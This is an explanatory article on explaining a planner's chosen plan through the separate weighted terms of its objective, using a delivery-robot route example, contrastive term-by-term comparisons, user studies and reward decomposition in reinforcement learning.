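# Explaining a planner's chosen plan by the separate terms of its objective

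## Planners, objectives and the routes used as an example

A planner is a program that compares possible courses of action by a stated objective and returns one of them, called the plan. The plan may be a route through a building, a trajectory for a car, a sequence of actions for a Mars rover, or a policy (a rule giving an action for every state). Many planners score each candidate by adding up several named terms, such as travel time, collision risk and discomfort, and look for the plan with the lowest total.

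Engineers often use these costs to explain the planner's result because the costs have names that people understand. For example, they might say that the robot took the corridor because the office route risked a collision. Such an explanation is an attribution, a statement of how far each cost accounts for the choice of a plan. Although the total is a sum of the separate costs, the choice among plans does not necessarily divide into parts in the same way.

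### The objective

Write $p$ for a candidate plan and $c_i(p)$ for the amount of cost $i$ that it incurs. The planner multiplies each cost by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$J(p) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(p)$$

Each $c_i$ is an objective term, and each product $w_i c_i(p)$ is a weighted cost. The planner looks for the plan with the smallest $J(p)$ among those that satisfy its constraints, the conditions that a plan must meet to be a candidate at all. (Planners that maximise a sum of rewards fit the same scheme with the signs reversed.)

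The robot planner in *Bi3* (2026), a dataset paper on robots that move among people, has an objective with three terms: squared distance from the goal, intrusion into personal space, and leaving the permitted workspace. *Track A* (Chen, Wang and Pei, 2026) describes a planner for a drone that has to keep a walking person in view. Its five terms are step length, distance from a preferred viewpoint, blocked lines of sight, closeness to obstacles and change of altitude, with weights of 1, 2, 18, 8 and 0.15. Constraints keep the drone 3 to 50 metres from the person, at least 1.5 metres from any obstacle, and within an altitude band. A plan is therefore penalised if it brings the drone within 5 metres of an obstacle and ruled out if it brings the drone within 1.5 metres.

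An exact search guarantees that no permitted plan has a lower total than the one it returns. An approximate search may miss a better plan. The drone planner can miss one because it keeps only the 2,048 partial plans with the lowest totals at each time step.

### Three routes for a delivery robot

The running example takes its setting from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020). A robot has to carry a package across a building. It should arrive soon, avoid collisions, and stay out of areas where it would disturb people. The numbers below are invented and already include the weights.

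| Route | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| R | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Route P is a detour along a public corridor. Route Q is a short cut through a cluttered wing of private offices. Route R is the longest and has no obstacles, but it passes a few semi-private rooms. All three satisfy the constraints, and the search is exact because there are only three candidates. The planner picks P. The margin, which is the difference in total cost between the chosen plan and an alternative, is 8 over Q and 3 over R.

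### Three questions about one choice

Someone who asks "why did the robot take route P?" could want to know any of these things:

- What does P cost under each term?
- Why did P beat a particular alternative, such as Q?
- Would the planner still choose P if a term were absent or had a different weight?

People often run them together, and usually they answer the question about P's own costs and treat the others as settled.

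Time accounts for 10 of the 12 units in P's cost, or 83%, and collision and intrusion account for about 8% each. A planner minimises cost, so a large cost is never in itself a reason for choosing a plan. The choice depends on how costs differ between plans, which no percentage computed from P's row alone can show. P's time cost is 6 units higher than Q's, which counts against P, but the planner prefers P because Q's collision and intrusion costs are each 7 units higher, and 14 outweighs 6. Compared with R, time favours P by 2 units, although time's share of P's cost is still 83%. The next section sets out this kind of comparison formally.

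The share is also a poor guide to what would happen if the objective changed. Time makes up most of P's cost, but without the time term the totals would be 2 for P, 16 for Q and 3 for R, so the planner would still pick P. If the weight on time were tripled, the totals would be 32, 28 and 39, and the planner would switch to Q.

The same mistake occurs in working software. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, part of a navigation package for robots, scores candidate trajectories with named, weighted "critics" for things such as the goal, obstacles and alignment with the path. By default it samples 1,000 random candidates and blends them, giving lower-cost ones more influence. For debugging, it can publish each critic's cost summed over all the candidates, and the documentation recommends this figure for understanding "the relative impact of each critic on the final trajectory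 choice". On the three routes the sums would be 26 for time, 9 for collision and 12 for intrusion, so time would again rank first.

A sum over candidates cannot measure impact on the choice, because it includes costs that every candidate shares. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) gives the usual blending formula. A candidate with total cost $L$ gets influence proportional to $\exp(-(L - L_{\min})/\lambda)$, where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest total in the batch and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the blend favours cheap candidates. Suppose that one critic adds 100 to each of 1,000 candidates. Both $L$ and $L_{\min}$ rise by 100, the difference stays the same, and the robot moves exactly as it would have without that critic. The critic's published sum is nevertheless 100,000. (A sum of zero is more informative: it does show that a critic added nothing,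 which helps in finding terms that never switch on.)

Experimental evidence also suggests that people cannot judge whether a plan is the best choice from its own costs alone. Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 online participants a price list, such as one dollar per second of travel, and asked whether a robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. A control group of 49 saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives, with what each would gain and lose, and their odds of answering correctly were about 3.8 times those of the control group (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). For scenarios where the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the fitted coefficients imply that a typical participant was right about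 44% of the time without the alternatives and about 75% of the time with them.

Sukkerd and colleagues excluded anyone who could not work out the proposed route's total cost, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. The control group lacked the other rows of the table. Participants did not have to name the term responsible for a choice or predict a new choice under new weights, so the result is mainly about comparison.

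### Origin of the question "why this plan and not that one?"

In research on explainable planning, the usual starting point is a position paper by Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), *Explainable Planning*. They list six questions that a planner's users might ask. The simplest is "Why did you do that?", and they argue that for a short plan it is probably a disguised comparison: the user can see what the action is for, but would have done something else. Their next question makes the alternative explicit, and another adds a yardstick, asking why the plan is more efficient, safer or cheaper than what the user had in mind. (The remaining three concern actions that the planner cannot take, and when it does or does not need to replan.)

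The metric matters because one plan may take longer but cost less than another, and which is better then depends on the relative value of time and money. If the user judges plans by a different metric from the planner's, Fox and colleagues consider it a valid explanation to point this out, provided that the original plan is better by the planner's metric.

Fox and colleagues illustrate the method with two rovers that collect samples and pictures. The planner sends Rover0 to take a rock sample, and the user asks why Rover1 did not take it. To answer, they remove Rover0's action from the model and plan again. The new plan lasts about 63 time units instead of 53, so they answer that not using Rover0 here makes the plan worse. They admit that this is not very satisfying. The metric in this example is duration alone, so the comparison shows only how much longer the new plan takes. With a sum of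 named terms, one can at least ask which terms account for the difference.

Contrastive explanation is older than its use in planning. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) traces it to philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that MYCIN, an early expert system, let users ask "Why didn't you do X?". He adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that explaining why one thing happened rather than another means citing a difference between the two cases. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and feet are good evidence for "crow", but they don't explain why the bird is not a magpie, since magpies have them too. Reporting that time makes up 83% of P's cost has the same defect, because it doesn't identify a difference between P and the alternative.

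In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed plans from three planning scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151, about 90% of all the questions, as comparisons about a specific decision. That figure depends on a generous reading of "comparison", because the largest group, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out, without naming an alternative action. An explainer would still have to find a suitable alternative before comparing any costs.

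Later work kept the basic form. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write the question as "Why π?" or "Why not π′?", where π is the plan and π′ is the alternative, or foil. They treat a bare "Why π?" as implicitly comparing π with every other plan. The tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still answers by changing the model, planning again and comparing the two plans' duration and length. An overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, still refers readers to the 2017 position paper.

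### What a reliable attribution has to do

Fox and colleagues conceded that there is no clear way to define a good explanation. A planner's written objective lets us be more definite, at least about what would make an attribution unreliable.

The attribution has to match the objective that the planner used, including its weights and constraints at that moment. In Nav2, for example, the path-alignment critic switches off when an obstacle blocks the local path, and by default the goal critic applies only within 1.4 metres of the goal. It would therefore be wrong to cite path alignment when explaining how the robot moves round a blockage, because that term was not in the sum.

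An attribution should also predict what happens when terms change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes as a general principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to explaining agents trained to play a survival game. They break a draft explanation into claims and test the doubtful ones on the agent. If the explanation attributes a decision to some feature, editing that feature should change the decision. With this check, predictions drawn from the explanations were right 46% of the time, against 20% for the best earlier method. Both papers deal with the inputs to a learned model. For an objective term, the corresponding test is to change the term and rerun the planner.

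The choice of which change to make can also reverse the verdict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure deletes the features an explanation picks out, and another keeps only those features. Both tests can be applied to the intrusion term. With intrusion alone, the routes' objective values are 1, 8 and 3, and the planner picks P. With intrusion deleted, the values are 11, 12 and 12, and the planner still picks P. Intrusion is therefore sufficient for the choice but not necessary. Calling intrusion "important" leaves it unclear which of these two properties is meant.

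Finally, an attribution should not depend on arbitrary choices about how costs are measured. If the robot's designers start the clock before loading, adding 20 units of time to every route, P's total becomes 32 and the time share rises from 83% to 94%, but P's margins over Q and R are still 8 and 3. Raw weights also depend on the choice of units. *Bi3* describes its weights as the relative importance of each cost, but one of its terms is a squared distance and another is either 0 or 1. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres, the squared term grows 10,000-fold, so its weight has to shrink 10,000-fold to keep the robot's behaviour the same.

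Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling their terms to comparable ranges before weighting them. Even then, a term's weight does not show how much it influences the choice of plan. The term for blocked lines of sight has by far the largest weight in their objective, 18, but on one densely planted test map, none of the planned trajectories ever gave the drone a clear view of its target. They attribute this to the vegetation rather than to a failure of the search. If every candidate's view was equally blocked, the term added the same amount to each candidate's total and so had no effect on the choice.

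## Comparing the chosen plan with an alternative, term by term

Costs that two plans share cannot decide between them, so an explanation of the choice has to subtract one plan's costs from the other's. For a chosen plan $p$ and an alternative $q$, the term-by-term difference is a list with one entry for each objective term:

$$\Delta_i = w_i\, c_i(q) - w_i\, c_i(p)$$

A positive entry means that the term favours the chosen plan, and a negative entry means that it favours the alternative. The entries add up to $J(q) - J(p)$, which is the margin. These are the differences for the delivery robot's routes:

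| Comparison | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q minus P | −6 | +7 | +7 | 8 |
| R minus P | +2 | −1 | +2 | 3 |

The terms in each row add up exactly to its margin, but the terms that favour P differ between rows. Time counts against P in the comparison with Q and for it in the comparison with R. Collision does the opposite, and only intrusion favours P in both. Whether travel time helped P therefore depends on the alternative. Averaging the rows doesn't remove this dependence. The averages are −2, +3 and +4.5, but they describe a comparison with a route that doesn't exist, and they would change if the planner considered a fourth route.

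The entries are also meaningful only relative to each other. Doubling every weight doubles every entry without changing the choice, so a collision difference of 7 has to be compared with the opposing 6.

### The smallest set of terms that settles a comparison

Three differences are easy to read at once, but some objectives have many more terms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) mentions a system for playing the video game Dota 2 whose reward is a sum of more than ten types. The paper concerns agents that learn by trial and error, and it compares two actions by the future reward of each type that the agent expects from them (the next section explains how an agent learns these values). The authors draw the differences as a bar chart, then shorten the list to what they call a minimal sufficient explanation. For costs, the procedure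 is:

1. Add up the sizes of all the differences that count against the chosen plan. Call the sum $d$.
2. Take the differences in the plan's favour, from the largest down, and stop as soon as their total exceeds $d$. These are the reported advantages.
3. Subtract the smallest reported advantage from that total, and call the result $v$. Take the differences against the plan, from the largest down, until their total exceeds $v$. These are the reported disadvantages.

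Step 2 gives the smallest set, because no other set of the same size can have a larger total. Step 3 shows why the set can't be smaller. If it lost even its least important advantage, the reported disadvantages would outweigh the remaining advantages.

P's only disadvantage against Q is time, so $d = 6$. P has an advantage of 7 on collision and another 7 on intrusion, and either is enough to outweigh time. The explanation is therefore "collision outweighs time" or "intrusion outweighs time", depending on the tie-break. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the set with the larger total and then use lexicographic order, which selects collision here because it comes first alphabetically. A reader who sees only this short explanation could easily conclude that intrusion played no part, although its difference is just as large and P would still beat Q by 7 to 6 without the collision term.

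If Q took 1 unit of time instead of 4, the time difference would be −9 and neither advantage would be enough alone. The procedure would report both advantages, along with time as the disadvantage that makes both necessary ($v = 7$, and 9 exceeds 7). The explanation would then include all three terms, so it would be no shorter than the full list. The procedure can shorten longer lists. For example, with advantages of 9, 5 and 1 against disadvantages of 10 and 1, the explanation is that 9 and 5 outweigh 10, and the two small terms are omitted.

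When every difference favours the chosen plan, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty to show that the plan is better in all respects. A programmer has to code this case separately, because the strict inequality in step 2 would otherwise keep one advantage.

The authors used the method on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They expected the agent to fire its main engine near the landing pad mostly to avoid the crash penalty. Instead, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the rewards for speed and distance from the pad, which are meant to guide learning. This is useful for an engineer to know because the real aim is to land safely.

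*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) gives an earlier, stricter definition of an explanation for recommendations from a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions with uncertain outcomes. The explanation must show that the recommended action beats every other action, even if each term it leaves out takes its worst possible value.

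For the routes, suppose the worst value of each term is the highest in the table: 12 for time, 8 for collision and 8 for intrusion. P's total has to stay below 15, the total of its closest rival, R. If the explanation gives only P's collision cost, P's total could be as high as 12 + 1 + 8 = 21, which is too high. If it gives collision and intrusion, the total is at most 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, which is low enough. This explanation needs two terms, but it covers Q and R together and avoids a choice between collision and intrusion. It leaves out time, which makes up 83% of P's cost. The explanation also depends on the worst values. If the worst possible time were 20, it would have to include time as well, even if no serious competitor took that long.

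In practice the stricter explanations were still short. Khan and colleagues tested a model that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. It had 19 possible terms, but no explanation needed more than 6 in any of 382 randomly generated starting situations. In a second model, which recommends university courses, one term was enough in 134 cases and two were needed in 48. Closer decisions needed more terms. On average, the second-best choice was worth 46% as much as the best in the one-term cases and 81% as much in the two-term cases.

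The researchers also showed course recommendations to 37 computer science students. Although the explanations already covered every alternative, students kept asking why one option was better than another, especially one they preferred. The researchers extended the system to answer these questions by giving the same terms for the student's option.

### Letting the planner choose the alternatives

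When a user doesn't propose a route, the robot has to choose an alternative itself. An alternative that is worse in every way makes the comparison useless, because almost any plan looks good beside it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore use only Pareto-optimal alternatives. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other permitted plan is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. All three routes qualify because Q is the fastest, R has the lowest collision cost, and P has the lowest intrusion cost.

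Their method looks for one alternative per quality. To find one that improves on quality $i$, it solves a new planning problem:

$$\min_q \; \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, c_j(q) + \varepsilon\, c_i(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(q) \le c_i(p) - \delta_i$$

The constraint requires an improvement of at least $\delta_i$ on quality $i$. The objective minimizes the other costs, with only a small weight $\varepsilon$ on quality $i$ itself. The solution must be Pareto-optimal, because a plan that was at least as good on every quality and better on at least one would also satisfy the constraint and have a lower total.

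Requiring less travel time than route P gives route Q, and requiring a lower collision cost gives route R. No route has a lower intrusion cost than P, so the program reports that P is already the best on intrusion. It puts each alternative into a fixed template. For Q, it would produce roughly, "I could reduce travel time by 6 by taking route Q instead. However, this would increase collision cost by 7 and intrusion by 7. I decided not to do that because the shorter time is not worth the increase in the other two."

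Because the robot in the study faces uncertain outcomes, its plan is a policy. Standard methods for this kind of constrained problem can return a policy that picks actions at random with certain probabilities. Sukkerd and colleagues add yes-or-no variables that force a single action in each state, since such a policy is easier to describe and suits a task that the robot performs only once. (Some of the alternatives found this way are plans that no choice of weights would select, which a later section takes up.)

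The size of the required improvement strongly affects the explanation. Suppose a fourth route, S, has costs of 9, 3 and 1. Its total is 13, so the planner still chooses P. If the method requires a time saving of at least 1, it now returns S instead of Q, because S has much lower collision and intrusion costs. The explanation is then that saving 1 unit of time is not worth 2 more units of collision cost. Intrusion no longer appears in the comparison, although neither P nor the objective has changed. If the method requires a saving of at least 5, it returns Q again.

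Sukkerd and colleagues note that requiring only a small improvement in one quality can produce an alternative too similar to the chosen plan to show a tradeoff. They therefore set a larger target as a soft constraint. The alternative must be no worse than the chosen plan on that quality, and it is penalised if it falls short of the target. They let the designer, or a user who asks for a particular improvement, choose the target and penalty.

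The template gives the gains and losses but not the weights, though a rejected alternative reveals something about them. In *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a set of slides from the same group, a robot takes a corridor that needs 2 minutes and has a 0.05 probability of collision instead of one that needs 1 minute and has a 0.2 probability. If the objective is a weighted sum of travel time and collision probability, a 0.15 increase in that probability must count at least as much as 1 extra minute, so a certain collision must count at least as much as about 6.7 minutes of travel. A user who thinks this is far too high or far too low has found a disagreement with the robot's objective.

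### Qualities without natural units

Users can understand "one minute longer", but "7 more units of intrusion" means little to anyone who didn't design the robot. Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish standard measurements, such as time, from counts of events, such as collisions, and from properties with no standard measurement, such as intrusiveness. The designer assigns an intrusiveness penalty to each kind of area, and the planner adds up the penalties.

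A sum of penalties has no clear meaning outside the planner. If the penalty is 1 for a semi-private room and 3 for a private office, a score of 3 could mean three semi-private rooms or one private office, and the people in the building may not regard these as equivalent. The explanation therefore gives the expected number of events at each level, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. This is easier to picture, but users then need to know the penalties to check that the differences add up to the margin.

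### Alternatives that the user has in mind

A Pareto-optimal alternative may not be the one the user had in mind. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues let the user draw the expected trajectory by setting waypoints. They point out that comparing costs makes sense only if both trajectories satisfy the constraints, and hand-drawn ones often don't. In one of their simulations, the user asks why a robot did not approach a handle from the front, but that movement would make the robot hit an object behind it. The program searches for a trajectory that is close to the user's and satisfies the constraints, prompts the user to confirm that this is what they meant, and compares it with the planner's trajectory.

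The answer is only that the planner's trajectory has a lower cost than the alternative. The cost in this example has a single term, based on speed, so it can't be broken down. Brandão and colleagues say that a useful answer might need to show what contributes to the difference in cost. They asked 29 roboticists to rate four kinds of explanation, and the median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each. These ratings don't show whether the roboticists understood the planner any better.

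Garlan proposes a similar method for the delivery robot. A "why not?" question becomes a constraint, the planner solves the problem again, and the program explains the tradeoffs in the new solution. The user can then add further constraints to narrow the question.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied programs that choose actions from a tree of goals according to their beliefs and preferences. To explain why a program did one thing instead of another, his method removes every reason that applies equally to both. In an example about fetching coffee, a full explanation of why the program took its own staff card has six parts, but the explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two, that it had its own card and that it preferred using that one.

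The study asked 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios, preferred the full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking of tossing it, so they weren't wondering why the robot chose one method over the other. The same can happen with costs. Someone who wonders why the robot avoided route R learns nothing useful from being told that Q would have saved 6 units of time.

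A robot may also have two finished plans and need to explain how they differ. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, compare such plans by cost, duration and number of tasks, using relations such as "is cheaper than" and "is faster than". Their program describes only the differences, so its accounts are shorter than those of an earlier method. They tested it with objective measures, not with users. For a weighted sum, an explanation would need the size of each difference as well as its direction. P is slower than Q but better on the other two terms, and it wins because its weighted advantage on those two terms, 14, exceeds its weighted disadvantage on time, 6.

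### Looking at many weightings

Later work from the delivery-robot team compares many plans instead of a single alternative. *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) describes running a planner repeatedly with different weights and recording each plan and its costs. Statistical methods then show which qualities tend to rise and fall together, group similar plans, and identify the decisions that separate the groups. Garlan's slides give the groups names such as "the fast" and "the intrusiveness-avoidant". *Focusing on What Matters* (Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues) reports using related methods in software architecture and manufacturing as well. These methods give a user an overview of the available tradeoffs, whereas the term-by-term difference explains one result in detail.

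In a small example from Wohlrab and colleagues' 2022 paper, a robot can take a short path with a travel cost of 3.414, a collision cost of 1 and an intrusion cost of 3, or a long path with costs of 4, 2 and 0. Each cost is converted to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the highest cost of that type on any possible path and subtracting the result from 1. The short path scores 0.147, 0.5 and 0, and the long path scores 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the planner picks the long path. Comparing the terms shows that the short path is better on travel and collision, but its combined advantage of 0.647 on those terms is less than the long path's advantage of 1 on intrusion.

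This way of scaling makes the differences depend on paths that the robot would never take. Suppose that a third path becomes available, as slow and as collision-prone as the long one, with an intrusion cost of 12. After rescaling, the third path scores 0 on every term, but the short path's intrusion score rises from 0 to 0.75. The long path's advantage on intrusion therefore shrinks to 0.25, and the planner switches to the short path. The choice and its explanation have both changed, even though the costs of the two original paths are the same. Fixed scales avoid this problem because a path's scores then depend only on its own costs.

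### Whether the comparison helps people judge a plan

The best direct evidence on term-by-term comparison is still the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 7 who gave invalid answers to the cost calculation or to an easy question.

The researchers paired each of 16 price lists with three building maps, which gave 48 questions. Each participant had one price list and answered three questions, for a total of 297 answers. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. The group that saw alternatives also read the filled-in template for each one. In their analysis, the researchers allowed for some participants being better at the task and some questions being harder.

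The paper's discussion describes the 3.8-fold rise in the odds of a correct answer as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but odds are not probabilities, and the change in probability is smaller. The fitted model implies these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and question:

| Group | Robot had the participant's priorities | Robot had other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 68% | 44% |
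| With alternatives | 89% | 75% |

Performance was worse when the priorities differed, with the odds of a correct answer 0.36 times as high (95% interval 0.19 to 0.70). One reason may be that people tend to accept what the robot proposes. Garlan reports this tendency in the control group and warns that it could lead to too much trust. The control group could barely tell good plans from bad ones. In the table, its typical member would accept the robot's plan 68% of the time when it was the best and 56% of the time when it was not. With the alternatives, the figures are 89% and 25%.

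Confidence rose by 0.42 points on the five-point scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.74). It was about the same whether or not the robot shared the participant's priorities, so people did not notice they were making more mistakes in the harder cases. The researchers combined the two measures into a score from −4 to +4, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. The explanations raised this score by 1.72 points.

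Participants could judge whether a plan fitted their given preference by calculating the cost of each alternative and checking whether any was lower, ignoring the robot's stated reason. This method would have worked even if the template had named the wrong term as decisive, as long as it gave the correct costs. No group saw the alternatives without the robot's reasons, so the experiment can't show how much each of them helped. It also doesn't test whether the explanation identifies the cause of the planner's choice.

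More recent studies give reason not to substitute trust or satisfaction ratings for such a test. In Winikoff's experiment, people who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full explanations. The median ratings on a five-point scale were 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 and 3.5.

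Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, came closer to testing whether people can identify an objective. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. One hundred participants tried to identify each agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with a picture of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent.

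How well participants thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose, with participants right 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. For the other goals, accuracy with the forecast was close to chance. The forecast gave the total reward at each step, and none of the four explanations divided the reward into named terms.

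## Splitting predicted future reward by term

Comparing costs term by term is simple when both plans are complete. A policy is harder to explain because it gives only an action for each state, and the cost of an action depends on the actions that follow. Explaining a single action therefore requires predicting how much of each cost it will lead to.

Suppose the delivery robot has two junctions on the way to its routes. At the first, turning right commits it to route P, and turning left leads to the second, where it chooses between Q and R. A robot that minimises total cost will choose R, which has the lower total. The costs of turning left are then 12 for time, 0 for collision and 3 for intrusion. If the robot always took the quickest route from the second junction, it would choose Q, and the costs of the same left turn would be 4, 8 and 8.

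### Component values

A component value is the expected future reward of one type from taking an action and then following a given policy. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its rewards. For reward type $i$, state $s$, action $a$ and policy $\pi$, the component value is

$$V_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

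Here $r_i$ is the weighted reward of type $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (The usual symbol is $Q$, but $V$ avoids confusion with route Q.)

For a fixed policy, the component values add up to the total value:

$$\sum_i V_i^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i r_i(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right] = V^\pi(s,a)$$

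This follows from the linearity of expectation. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the quantities depend on each other. The split still holds, for example, if trips with more collisions also tend to be slower. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that each reward component can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the total reward is a weighted sum of the components. But the expected value of every component must be calculated for the same policy, and some learning methods don't do this.

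Erwig, Fern and colleagues first used component values for explanation in 2018, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They trained an agent to collect fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning, with a separate reward type for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving up. The disadvantages of moving right totaled 0.20, and its advantages on just three fruits totaled 0.22, which was enough to outweigh them.

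### Three rules for learning the values

Earlier researchers had split rewards mainly to speed up learning, so they didn't necessarily need each component value to be correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning methods to find out which ones give values suitable for explanation. In all of them, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives rewards $r_i$ and arrives in state $s'$. Each component value then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

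$$V_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma V_i(s',a')\right]$$

The methods differ in the next action, $a'$, that they use in the target:

- HRA (hybrid reward architecture) uses whichever next action is best for each component on its own, so different components can use different actions.
- drSARSA uses the action that the agent takes next while exploring, which is sometimes random.
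- drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the next action with the best total, and uses it for every component.

Suppose that the delivery robot doesn't discount later costs, and that while exploring it takes Q from the second junction one time in ten. The methods then give these costs for turning left at the first junction:

| Method | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
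| HRA | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| drSARSA | 11.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| drQ | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

For the left turn, HRA combines the time cost of Q with the collision and intrusion costs of R and predicts a total of 7, although no route has all three costs. Turning right has a cost of 12, so the robot turns left. At the second junction it has to pick one route, and it takes R, at a cost of 15. In general, HRA overestimates future reward because it adds up the best results for each component even when no single course of action can achieve them all. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited training.

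With drSARSA, the robot correctly turns right, but its values describe the policy it follows while exploring. The 0.8 units of collision penalty come from trips along Q that the robot won't make once it stops exploring. drSARSA therefore estimates that turning left is better by only 0.2 on the collision term, when the true difference is 1. The robot can't simply explore less, because it has to try actions it doesn't prefer in order to learn what penalties they bring.

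drQ avoids both problems. Once the totals are correct, the next action with the best total is the one that the optimal policy takes, so every component value describes that policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the component values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the step size $\alpha$ must shrink at a suitable rate. (The step sizes must have an infinite sum, but their squares must have a finite one.) These are the standard conditions for Q-learning, the method that drQ extends.

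The totals converge by the usual proof for Q-learning. The components need a new proof because the best next action can keep changing while the totals are still wrong. This new proof shows that after a finite number of updates, further updates move the components steadily towards their correct values.

Ties complicate the split, because two optimal policies can have different component values. For example, if Q's intrusion cost were 3 instead of 8, Q and R would both cost 15 in total. The component costs of turning left could then be either (4, 8, 3) or (12, 0, 3), depending on how the robot broke the tie.

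The theorem also applies only to agents that keep a separate table entry for every state and action. Larger problems need neural networks, which estimate values for states the agent may never have visited. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended all three methods to neural networks, but the proof doesn't cover those versions.

### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Cliffworld is a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold worth 10 points and two treasures worth 1 and 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. Because the grid is small, the researchers calculated the correct component values exactly. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both found the best path, and their component values were almost exactly right. The bias from exploration that affects drSARSA in theory was therefore negligible here.

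The HRA agent failed because it kept walking into a wall in the square directly below the treasure until the episode ended. Moving up would have earned the treasure but ended the episode. HRA's value for every other move included both the treasure and the gold that the agent could still reach. The agent never went to get the gold, because it faced the same choice at the next step and made the same mistake. As with the delivery robot's imaginary cost of 7, the predicted total combined rewards from different courses of action.

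In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task from the previous section, a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The reward also includes penalties for using fuel and several shaping rewards meant to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that, with both drQ and drSARSA, the shaping rewards dominated the agent's decisions near the landing pad and at other points in the flight. The rewards for landing and for not crashing hardly affected its preferences. This result describes the agent's learned values. The researchers didn't retrain the agent without the shaping rewards, so they didn't test what it would do under a different objective.

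The HRA agent never learned to land and instead flew out of the frame or toppled over. Its component values showed that just before a crash it preferred doing nothing to firing the engine, because crashing would end the episode and so avoid further penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

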